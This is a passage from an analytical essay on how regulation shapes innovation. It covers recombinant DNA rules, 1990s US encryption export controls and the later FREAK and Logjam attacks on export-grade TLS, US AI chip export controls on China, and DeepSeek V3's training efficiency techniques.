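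Critics can reply that the restrictions delayed research to prevent a danger that was mostly imaginary. According to Stern, recombinant DNA experiments resumed only in the summer of 1976, about two years after Berg's letter, and most American laboratories could not work with natural human genes until the end of 1978. Stern notes that methods for sequencing and synthesising DNA advanced considerably during the moratorium. Redirected effort may explain some of this progress, but the moratorium cannot have prompted one of his main examples, Har Gobind Khorana's first artificial gene, which took 24 postdoctoral fellows nine years and was finished by 1976.

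In hindsight, the critics had the stronger case about ordinary experiments with K-12. That doesn't mean the conditions were a mistake in 1976, when nobody knew how a gut bacterium with tumour-virus genes would behave. Nor is the safety of K-12 evidence that the experiments NIH prohibited outright, such as those with DNA from smallpox virus, were safe. The more avoidable harm came from organising the testing too slowly. If NIH had started a full programme when Berg's letter asked for one, it might have been able to relax the rules sooner or defend them better.

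Chi-1776 met the standard that NIH had set for it, but scientists got most of their freedom back because NIH decided that ordinary K-12 was safe enough. Relaxing the rules also removed much of the demand for a safer microbe. Few laboratories had a reason to keep chi-1776 once they no longer needed it to get permission for their work, since its only advantage over ordinary K-12 was that it died more easily. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between a workaround and a substitute, the firm had more reason to choose the substitute if it expected tighter rules. Expecting the rules to be eased soon has the opposite effect, because waiting may be easier than spending 19 months disabling a bacterium.

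## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

The US rules on encryption applied only to exports, unlike NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which governed what scientists did inside American laboratories. Americans could write, buy, import and use encryption of any strength at home, but they needed the government's permission to send strong encryption abroad.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies and diplomats. By the 1990s businesses wanted it too, for bank transfers, email and sales over the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, stood to lose access to some of those communications as encryption spread, and the FBI worried that its wiretaps would become less useful.

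### Keys and bits

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper who knows the encryption method can try one key after another until the message becomes readable. Each added bit doubles the time this search takes.

In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the machine tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, testing every key would take:

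| Key length | Possible keys | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

Attackers soon did much better than this by using more computers or building special ones. In January 1997 a Berkeley student with 250 computers found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine cost less than $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. This kind of progress does not threaten 128-bit keys, because a machine that could test every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to test every 128-bit key.

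Two computers that have never communicated before also need a way to agree on a secret key over an open line. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on problems that are hard to solve with large numbers, such as finding a number's prime factors. Shortcuts can solve these problems much faster than guessing, so public keys have to be far longer than secret ones. The limit for easily exportable software was 512 bits, which is weak for a public key.

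### The export rules

The US government classed encryption as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces this to the years after the Second World War, when almost nobody but governments bought cryptographic equipment. Exporters needed a State Department licence specific to the product and customer, which could take weeks or months to get. Software companies that sold through distributors often didn't know who their customers were. The State Department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

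In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on easier export approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical reason for the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Companies built export versions to fit the 40-bit limit, as chip makers would later design AI chips to fall just under an export limit. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get permission for stronger encryption.

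The government then relaxed the rules in stages. Several of the changes involved key recovery, a feature that leaves a spare key with a third party so that the authorities can obtain it.

| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, through an easier procedure |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the company committed to developing key recovery; keys of any length in products that already had it |
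| December 1998 | 56-bit products without that commitment |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most buyers, after a technical review |
| October 2000 | Almost any encryption product to the European Union and eight other countries, without waiting for the review |

In December 1996 the government also moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which normally regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. This changed less than exporters had hoped, because the officials who handled encryption moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a vote on export policy. President Clinton also exempted encryption from the usual requirement that Commerce consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

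The January 2000 rules made a much bigger difference, but they did not end the controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, and it excluded high-end network equipment from the most generous provisions.

### Foreign products and foreign programmers

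The controls gave foreign companies a selling point. Netscape and Microsoft could offer most European customers only browsers with 40-bit encryption, so Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that protected their customers' traffic with 128-bit encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) quotes a 1998 report by an advisory committee to the US president, which found that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking. Brokat had won its place in that market because of its encryption, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

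Another foreign product, SafePassage, let people keep their 40-bit American browser and still get 128-bit encryption. It ran between the browser and the website and encrypted the traffic that crossed the internet, as Denning described in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (1997). This worked around the export rule even though the browser's maker had complied with it.

Foreign firms advertised their encryption as more secure than American exports. The British company JCP called American export products "crippled", and Cybernetica in Estonia promised long keys and no back doors (hidden ways for a government to get in).

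Some American companies moved part of their encryption work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues name PGP, RSA and Sun among those that bought foreign expertise and kept it overseas, so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. The government tried to limit this. From December 1996, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, Americans needed a licence to help foreigners develop the kinds of encryption it controlled. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but were designed to let customers add it. These measures made it harder for American firms to send their own know-how abroad or to export programs that others could add encryption to, but they couldn't stop foreign firms from hiring their own cryptographers.

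Other companies gave up on encryption. One told the National Research Council that it had removed all cryptography from a product because it expected export problems, including features that checked users' identities, which the rules allowed. The Council found that much of the industry either didn't know about such exemptions or didn't trust them.

### Printed code and the First Amendment

In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules permitted. It soon spread worldwide over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, but the case ended without charges or an explanation.

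MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government didn't challenge the publisher's implicit claim that the First Amendment protected the book, and Diffie and Landau suggest that this is why the investigation of Zimmermann ended without charges. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

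The government maintained that its export controls covered source code in electronic form but not on paper, even though a program scanned from a book works exactly like one copied from a disk. People could therefore still export PGP by printing its source code in a book and scanning it abroad, which was less convenient than sending it electronically.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the distinction in court. He wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm electronically, and argued that it was unconstitutional for the government to require him to get a licence first. A federal district court agreed, and so did the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government issued the rules of January 2000 and persuaded the court that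 the dispute was moot.

Judges in other courts had ruled both ways on similar challenges. The Congressional Research Service found that the outcome generally depended on whether the judge saw the code as expression or as a working device. The Supreme Court never decided the question. Still, Bernstein's victories probably made the government more willing to relax the rules, since a defeat in the Supreme Court could have ended its control over source code.

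### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls needed evidence that foreigners could already buy strong encryption outside the United States. Hoffman's team at George Washington University supplied some in June 1999, when Congress was considering a bill to loosen the rules.

Hoffman's team started with a database that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had kept from 1993 to 1997. It listed 656 encryption products from 29 countries outside the United States. The team spent three weeks updating it by posting requests on mailing lists, reading trade magazines and searching the web, and found another 149 products, for a total of 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 used algorithms with keys longer than the 56 bits of the US government's own standard. The team judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy,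 an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated a 1999 survey when governments were again discussing compulsory back doors. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and software repositories. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. According to them, the 1999 survey had shown that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world.

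A count of products can't support that claim. The web was growing quickly in the 1990s and companies were starting to do business on it, so foreign firms would have developed more encryption products under any American policy. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested combining their data with economic measures to separate the effects of regulation from those of the internet and online commerce.

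The Trusted Information Systems database also listed American products, which allows a rough comparison. According to Denning, it had 823 American and 570 foreign products in December 1996. A year later it had 963 American products, up 17 percent, and 656 foreign ones, up 15 percent. If the controls had been the main cause of growth abroad, foreign products should have increased faster than American ones. One year is too short to settle the question, and the American total includes products that companies had weakened for export, but these figures don't suggest that the industry was moving abroad. The 1999 survey can't extend the comparison, because the team didn't systematically update the American list.

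A count also gives a program with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. In 1996 the National Research Council found that very few foreign companies offered encryption built into general-purpose software, the kind most people use. A determined buyer could find a foreign product, but someone who bought an ordinary word processor or email program would probably not get strong encryption with it.

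Comparing the survey totals can be misleading. The 2016 survey counted a third fewer foreign products than the 1999 survey, which was done before the United States relaxed its controls. Schneier and colleagues attribute the drop to the internet, which made it easier for people anywhere to get the same software. They also call both totals lower bounds, and very few products from 1999 were still on the 2016 list.

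Brokat is better evidence of harm to American companies, because this foreign firm won customers with encryption that its American competitors weren't allowed to sell. The presidential advisory committee concluded that the controls were a serious factor in the computer security market, though not the only one. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast in 1998 that the US economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002 if the policy stayed in place. The government changed the policy in 2000, so nobody could check the forecast.

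The product surveys do establish that many people outside the United States knew how to build strong encryption. The US government's search for a new encryption standard confirmed this. Foreign individuals and companies submitted 10 of the 15 candidates, and in 2000 the government chose Rijndael, an algorithm designed in Belgium. The surveys may also have influenced policy. George Washington University's page about the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the 1999 study as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls.

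### Key recovery

The Clinton administration also tried to steer the industry toward encryption that would protect data from everyone except the authorities. Its first attempt was the Clipper chip of 1993, which used 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold part of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts. Few customers outside the government wanted the chip.

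The administration's next plan relied on key recovery. In one common design, the encryption program encrypts each message with a new key. It then encrypts that key with the public key of a recovery agent, such as an office within the user's company or an outside firm, and attaches it to the message. If the user loses the key, or an investigator has a warrant, the agent can decrypt the attached key.

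From December 1996, companies could export products with key recovery of any key length. A company without such a product could export 56-bit encryption until January 1999 if it submitted a business plan for developing one. The government was offering two years of better foreign sales in return for research on key recovery, its preferred substitute.

Customers wanted key recovery for stored files, because a company that loses the only key to its records loses the records. Denning found that manufacturers were already adding recovery features for this reason. Someone who loses the key to a phone call or a credit card payment, however, can repeat the call or payment, so a spare key to communications is mainly useful to people who want to listen in. A few companies, including Shell, wanted one to investigate their own employees, but most users had no reason to want one. Intercepted communications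 were a large part of what the NSA and the FBI wanted.

Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a product that might give the US government access to their messages. The presidential advisory committee reported that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. This was false, but the emphasis on key recovery made it easy to believe. The policy therefore also damaged the reputation of American products without key recovery. Utimaco, a German competitor, guaranteed on its website that no national rule required it to deposit its customers' keys. American customers could also refuse key recovery, because they could legally use 128-bit encryption without it.

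Encryption with key recovery keeps messages secret less reliably than encryption without it, because it creates another way for someone to read them, whereas a refrigerator that uses HFC-134a keeps food as cold as one that uses CFCs. The government could reward companies for planning a product with key recovery, but it couldn't make customers want one, and it had left them free to buy the alternatives.

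Companies could also easily exploit the bargain. A company could export 56-bit products as soon as the government accepted its plan to develop key recovery, but most of the development cost would come later, so a company that expected the policy to collapse had good reason to sign up. In September 1998, a little over three months before the two years ended, the administration announced that it would drop the requirement. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late" because customers around the world had already decided they wanted 128-bit keys.

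The administration considered the result a partial success. The Bureau of Export Administration noted in 1999 that companies were promoting "recoverable" products, which allow access to the original text without necessarily using a spare key. This standard was looser than the government's original one, and companies may have adopted it mainly where their customers already wanted it.

### The government's case

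After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the export controls had two main purposes: to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. The government didn't expect to stop the spread permanently.

The best argument that the controls delayed the spread of encryption is that most people don't look for it and use whatever comes with their software. American companies made much of that software and accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology. If they left strong encryption out, most foreigners would go without it, however many specialist products were available in Germany or Finland. The Council found that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide".

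Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but called them "remarkably effective", inside the United States as well as abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales in other countries. A second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to develop and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold the weak version to everyone.

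Diffie and Landau also explain why 40-bit encryption could trouble an intelligence agency that knew how to break it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can't do this if they are unreadable. The NSA estimated that a $30 million Cray supercomputer could find a 40-bit key in 10 minutes. At that rate it could break 144 messages a day, which is enough to follow one suspect but far too few to sort through millions of messages. The agency probably gained more from unencrypted messages than from breaking weak keys.

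Many people did go without encryption in the mid-1990s. Denning cites a count of about 650,000 public websites in December 1996, of which only 10 percent offered encrypted connections. The FBI's computer analysis team found encryption in about 7 of its 350 cases in 1994 (2 percent) and in 25 to 30 of 500 cases in 1996 (5 to 6 percent), so encryption was spreading among suspects but was still unusual.

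It is harder to say how much of this was due to the controls. The National Research Council noted that Americans rarely used encryption either, although no law limited their use of it. Perhaps most people everywhere didn't care about security. But if Diffie and Landau are right that the export rules also weakened products sold in the United States, the country is a poor comparison group. The Council thought indifference and the controls were probably both responsible.

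The Bureau of Export Administration argued that critics exaggerated both the availability of foreign encryption and the damage to American firms. It considered American products better overall and saw no serious threat to their dominance. In the 1998 fiscal year it received 1,753 applications to export encryption, approved 1,575 and denied only 13. Companies that expected a refusal could weaken the product first or not apply, so the low number of denials doesn't show that the controls were mild. Outsiders also could not fully check the Bureau's claims about foreign availability. President Clinton had stated in his 1996 order that the facts could not be discussed publicly without revealing classified information.

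The controls therefore probably delayed the routine use of strong encryption by several years. They did nothing to keep it from major powers, which designed their own ciphers, and little to keep it from a criminal willing to download a foreign program. The public record doesn't show how much useful intelligence the delay preserved, or how much harm came to people whose data went unprotected.

By 1999 the conditions that had made a delay possible were disappearing. Online commerce had created a demand for encryption that companies couldn't ignore. With open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, a foreign programmer could add strong encryption to an American operating system without the manufacturer's help. The US military also wanted to save money by buying commercial products, which would be secure enough only if companies could sell the same products abroad.

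Politics also contributed to the easing of controls. By September 1999, a House bill to liberalise exports had passed five committees, and Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. That month, he announced that the administration would relax its controls. European governments had meanwhile learned more about Echelon, a network that the United States and its allies used to intercept commercial communications. The European Union announced the end of most of its internal controls in June 2000, and the United States followed with similar changes a month later.

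### Export-grade encryption after 2000

The weak versions lasted much longer than the rules that required them. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses one. In the 1990s, American servers had to work with both full-strength browsers and the weaker ones companies sold abroad. So the designers of SSL, the standard for secure web connections, included deliberately weak methods, which became known as export-grade. These methods were still in SSL's successor, TLS, when it was released in 1999.

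Web server operators left export-grade encryption enabled to support old browsers. It seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested it. It also didn't make the operators' work harder, whereas laboratories dropped chi-1776, the weakened bacterium from the recombinant DNA rules, because it made their work harder every day.

In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in Paris announced an attack called FREAK, which made modern browsers use it anyway. The attacker has to control some part of the network between the browser and the server, such as the wireless router in a café. The attack then works as follows:

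1. The browser asks the server for ordinary encryption, and the attacker changes the request so that it asks for the export-grade kind.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts this key even though it never asked for export-grade encryption.
4. The browser uses the weak key to send the secret that will protect the rest of the connection.
5. The attacker, who has found the prime factors of the 512-bit number, reads the secret and can decrypt everything that follows.

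According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent only about $100 to factor an export-grade key that the NSA used for its public website. This let them insert material into the site but gave them no access to the agency's internal network. Most servers kept the same export-grade key until they were restarted, so an attacker who had broken it once could use it against many visitors.

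Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers still accepted export-grade keys of this type.

| Type of server | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

These figures show how many servers were open to the attack, but a visitor was at risk only if their browser was vulnerable too. Many people used such a browser, as Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome all needed fixes. The fall from 36.7 to 6.5 percent within a week suggests that most of these servers had no real need for export-grade encryption. By March 2016 the share was down to 1.8 percent, according to Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016).

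A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how it exploits Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret key, which depends on a large prime number. The export-grade version used primes of no more than 512 bits. As in FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request, but Logjam doesn't need a bug in the browser because the flaw is in the TLS standard. The server's signed message contains the prime but not the method the server has chosen, so the browser accepts the weak prime as part of an ordinary connection.

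The team needed a week of preparation to break a 512-bit prime, and could then work out the secret for an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The preparation was worthwhile because so many servers shared the same primes. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4 percent of secure websites accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and 92 percent of those used one of two primes. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

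In March 2016 researchers announced DROWN, an attack that exploited a version of SSL from 1995. That version's export-grade mode sent all but 40 bits of the secret key unencrypted. At the time, a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable, including some that had stopped using the old version but shared a key with one that still used it.

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its controls before engineers designed the 1996 version of SSL. That is probably right, because export-grade methods existed only to comply with the controls. But the government lifted most of the controls in 2000, and software makers and server operators could easily have removed the weak methods at any time in the next 15 years. It is unclear how often anyone used the attacks in that time, because an eavesdropper can decrypt a connection without leaving a trace.

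## US export controls on AI chips for China

Exports of AI chips are easier to control than exports of encryption, which a programmer could send abroad by printing the code in a book. A few American companies, above all Nvidia, design almost all of the best AI chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC in turn depends on machines that only a handful of companies can build. Since October 2022 the US government has used this reliance on a few suppliers to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the encryption controls under an earlier name, writes and enforces the rules.

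### The thresholds and the chips that fit under them

Thousands of chips work together to train a large AI model. Each does part of the arithmetic and constantly exchanges results with the others, so both its calculating speed and the speed of its links matter. The October 2022 rule set a limit on each. A chip needed a licence for China, which BIS would normally refuse, only if it reached both limits. The limit on links was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions. The limit on calculation was a score of 4,800 on a measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

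TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip was over both limits. A month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. In 2023 it also slowed the links on its newer, much faster H100 and sold that version as the H800.

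| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over | Over |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under | Under |

The A800 and H800 were workarounds that gave Chinese laboratories the full calculating speed of the chips the rule was meant to keep from them. BIS took a year to respond, and in October 2023 it dropped the limit on links, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, to stop companies from getting the same computing power from several smaller chips.

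Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just below the new rule's lower tier of control. That tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. In December 2023, before the H20 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government let Nvidia sell the H20 for more than a year, so her warning gave Nvidia little reason to stop designing workarounds.

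The H20 also showed that the government had been measuring too few properties of chips. A chip running a finished model has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory for every piece of text the model produces. Memory speed is therefore often the bottleneck, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This made the H20 a good chip for running finished models, although it was a poor one for training them.

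### Looser rules, then tighter ones

In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, which left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of chips it couldn't sell. The government reversed this decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, if the government received 25 percent. A January 2026 rule put this into practice by having BIS consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

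Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first figure matches the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, divided by the H20's, and the second matches it divided by the H200's. The change therefore loosened the controls considerably for any Chinese company that could get a licence.

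In November 2026 the government again tightened the rules, on rented computers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or a little over 200 B300s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

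The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are likely to divert chips, though it exempts American companies operating there. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced. The new rule is meant to keep companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI.

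### Chinese chips and the tools to make them

Chinese companies have replaced a large share of Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86 percent, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a blog post by the investment firm AdValorem.

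These figures count chips, so they are a poor measure of computing power, since an H200 has more than six times the TPP of an H20. They also combine chips used for training with chips used for running finished models. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. In terms of directed technical change, Chinese and American chips are close substitutes for running a finished model but poor substitutes for training a new one, because training puts more strain on the links between chips and most training software is written for Nvidia hardware.

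Both American rules and Chinese policy contributed to the shift. China's government was subsidising a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei released its first AI chip for training in 2019. In 2025, when the United States was again willing to let Nvidia sell the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese policy therefore caused some of Nvidia's lost sales, although that policy was partly a reaction to the American controls.

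The limits on chips should have helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, but separate limits on chipmaking machines held it back. The most important of these machines print circuits onto silicon with light. The best use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. In October 2022 the United States also restricted its own chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023.

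Chinese factories can still make advanced chips with older machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To draw lines much finer than this light allows in one pass, they print a single layer in several passes, each of which can ruin the chip. If each pass ruins 0.5 percent of chips and a chip has ten such layers, about 95 percent of chips survive with one pass per layer and 82 percent with four. Four passes also use the machines for four times as long. By late 2025 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was still at least two generations behind TSMC.

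In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it, so Huawei needed a new supplier for this part too.

The limits on chips give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, but the limits on chipmaking tools keep Huawei from making enough. People who favour selling Nvidia's chips to China argue that the sales deprive Huawei of customers and of the money it needs for research. Opponents answer that Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei one. The opponents' argument is stronger as long as the tool controls keep Chinese output low, but it will weaken if SMIC catches up.

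Stockpiling makes the effect of these limits harder to see. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded the AI company DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory before the 2024 restriction and got processors from TSMC through an intermediary. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought older machines while they could. Chinese laboratories still had a good deal of American technology in the first two or three years of the controls, so their achievements in that period are weak evidence of how well they can do without it.

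### Smuggled and rented computers

Many restricted chips also reached China illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. A recent chip draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be 750,000 to a million chips. Nvidia's sales to China in the first half of 2026 were in the same range.

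The public part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. The totals differ because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it first goes, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Some of these servers contain no AI chips, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which Nanos and colleagues consider far too much for ordinary servers. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

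The figures are convincing evidence that China imports a lot of AI servers through third countries, but weaker evidence of how many of those imports were illegal. BIS was considering licences for the H200 in 2026, and a server with eight H200s could cost about that much. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also rests partly on private sources that Nanos and colleagues sell to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it the way atmospheric scientists could check illegal CFC-11 production.

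Renting was simpler and, until November 2026, legal in most cases. A Chinese company could train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. This is an easy form of relocation, since the engineers can stay at home. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule affected the market quickly. Nanos and colleagues report that by early December, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. But the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can apparently still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

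### Two DeepSeek techniques

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time. DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for its final training run cost $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese researchers to become more efficient. V3 is a good test of that claim because DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with the slowed links, and described its methods in detail.

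The first of these methods is called mixture of experts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary model, every token passes through every parameter. In V3, most layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them:

1. A component called the router compares the token with a stored profile of each expert and gives each expert a score.
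2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process the token, along with a ninth expert that processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

If the router kept choosing the same experts, the chips holding the other experts would sit idle, so DeepSeek's software lowers the scores of overused experts during training.

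V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computation. It would probably also have been better, so the saving for a given level of ability is much less than 18-fold.

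Mixture of experts creates a new problem, because the experts sit on different chips and the tokens have to travel to them. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as much time moving data as calculating. The H800 made this worse, since its links run at less than half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek's answer was a schedule it called DualPipe:

1. The software divides the training text into small batches and works on two at a time.
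2. While the tokens of one batch are travelling to their experts, the chip does calculations for the other.
3. The two batches then swap roles.
4. To keep the data moving, the software reserves 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for communication alone.

Suppose a step needs one second of calculation and one second of communication. The step takes two seconds if they run in turn, but only as long as the slower of the two if they overlap perfectly. Giving up 20 of the 132 units for communication stretches the calculation to 132 ÷ 112 = 1.18 seconds, so the step still takes about 40 percent less time than it would without overlap.

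### Whether scarcity made research more efficient

Some of DeepSeek's choices were clearly responses to the H800, as the theory of induced innovation predicts. Laboratories often split a single layer of a model across several chips, which requires very fast links. DeepSeek avoided this in training and said it did so because the H800's links were slow.

The larger savings came from techniques that predate the controls or are useful without them. Researchers described mixture of experts in 1991. Google applied it to large language models in 2017 and by early 2021 had trained one with more than a trillion parameters, before any of these controls existed and with as many chips as any company in the world. Overlapping communication with calculation is also useful on unrestricted hardware, because moving data has become a bottleneck for everyone. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the calculating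 speed of Nvidia's best chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the speed of their memory took more than three years to double.

American companies have strong reasons of their own to save computing power, since they pay for it and never have as much as they want. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cheapest of these models came from Google. Researchers at Berkeley developed PagedAttention, a widely used way of managing memory that lets a chip serve two to four times as many requests.

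Chinese developers themselves say that efficiency doesn't make up for missing chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model contained less knowledge about the world than the leading closed models because the company had trained it with less computing power.

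An efficient method multiplies the work a laboratory can do with its chips. If a technique makes each chip three times as useful, a laboratory with 2,000 chips can do the work of 6,000, but a rival with 20,000 that adopts the technique can do the work of 60,000. DeepSeek published its methods, so its rivals could adopt them.

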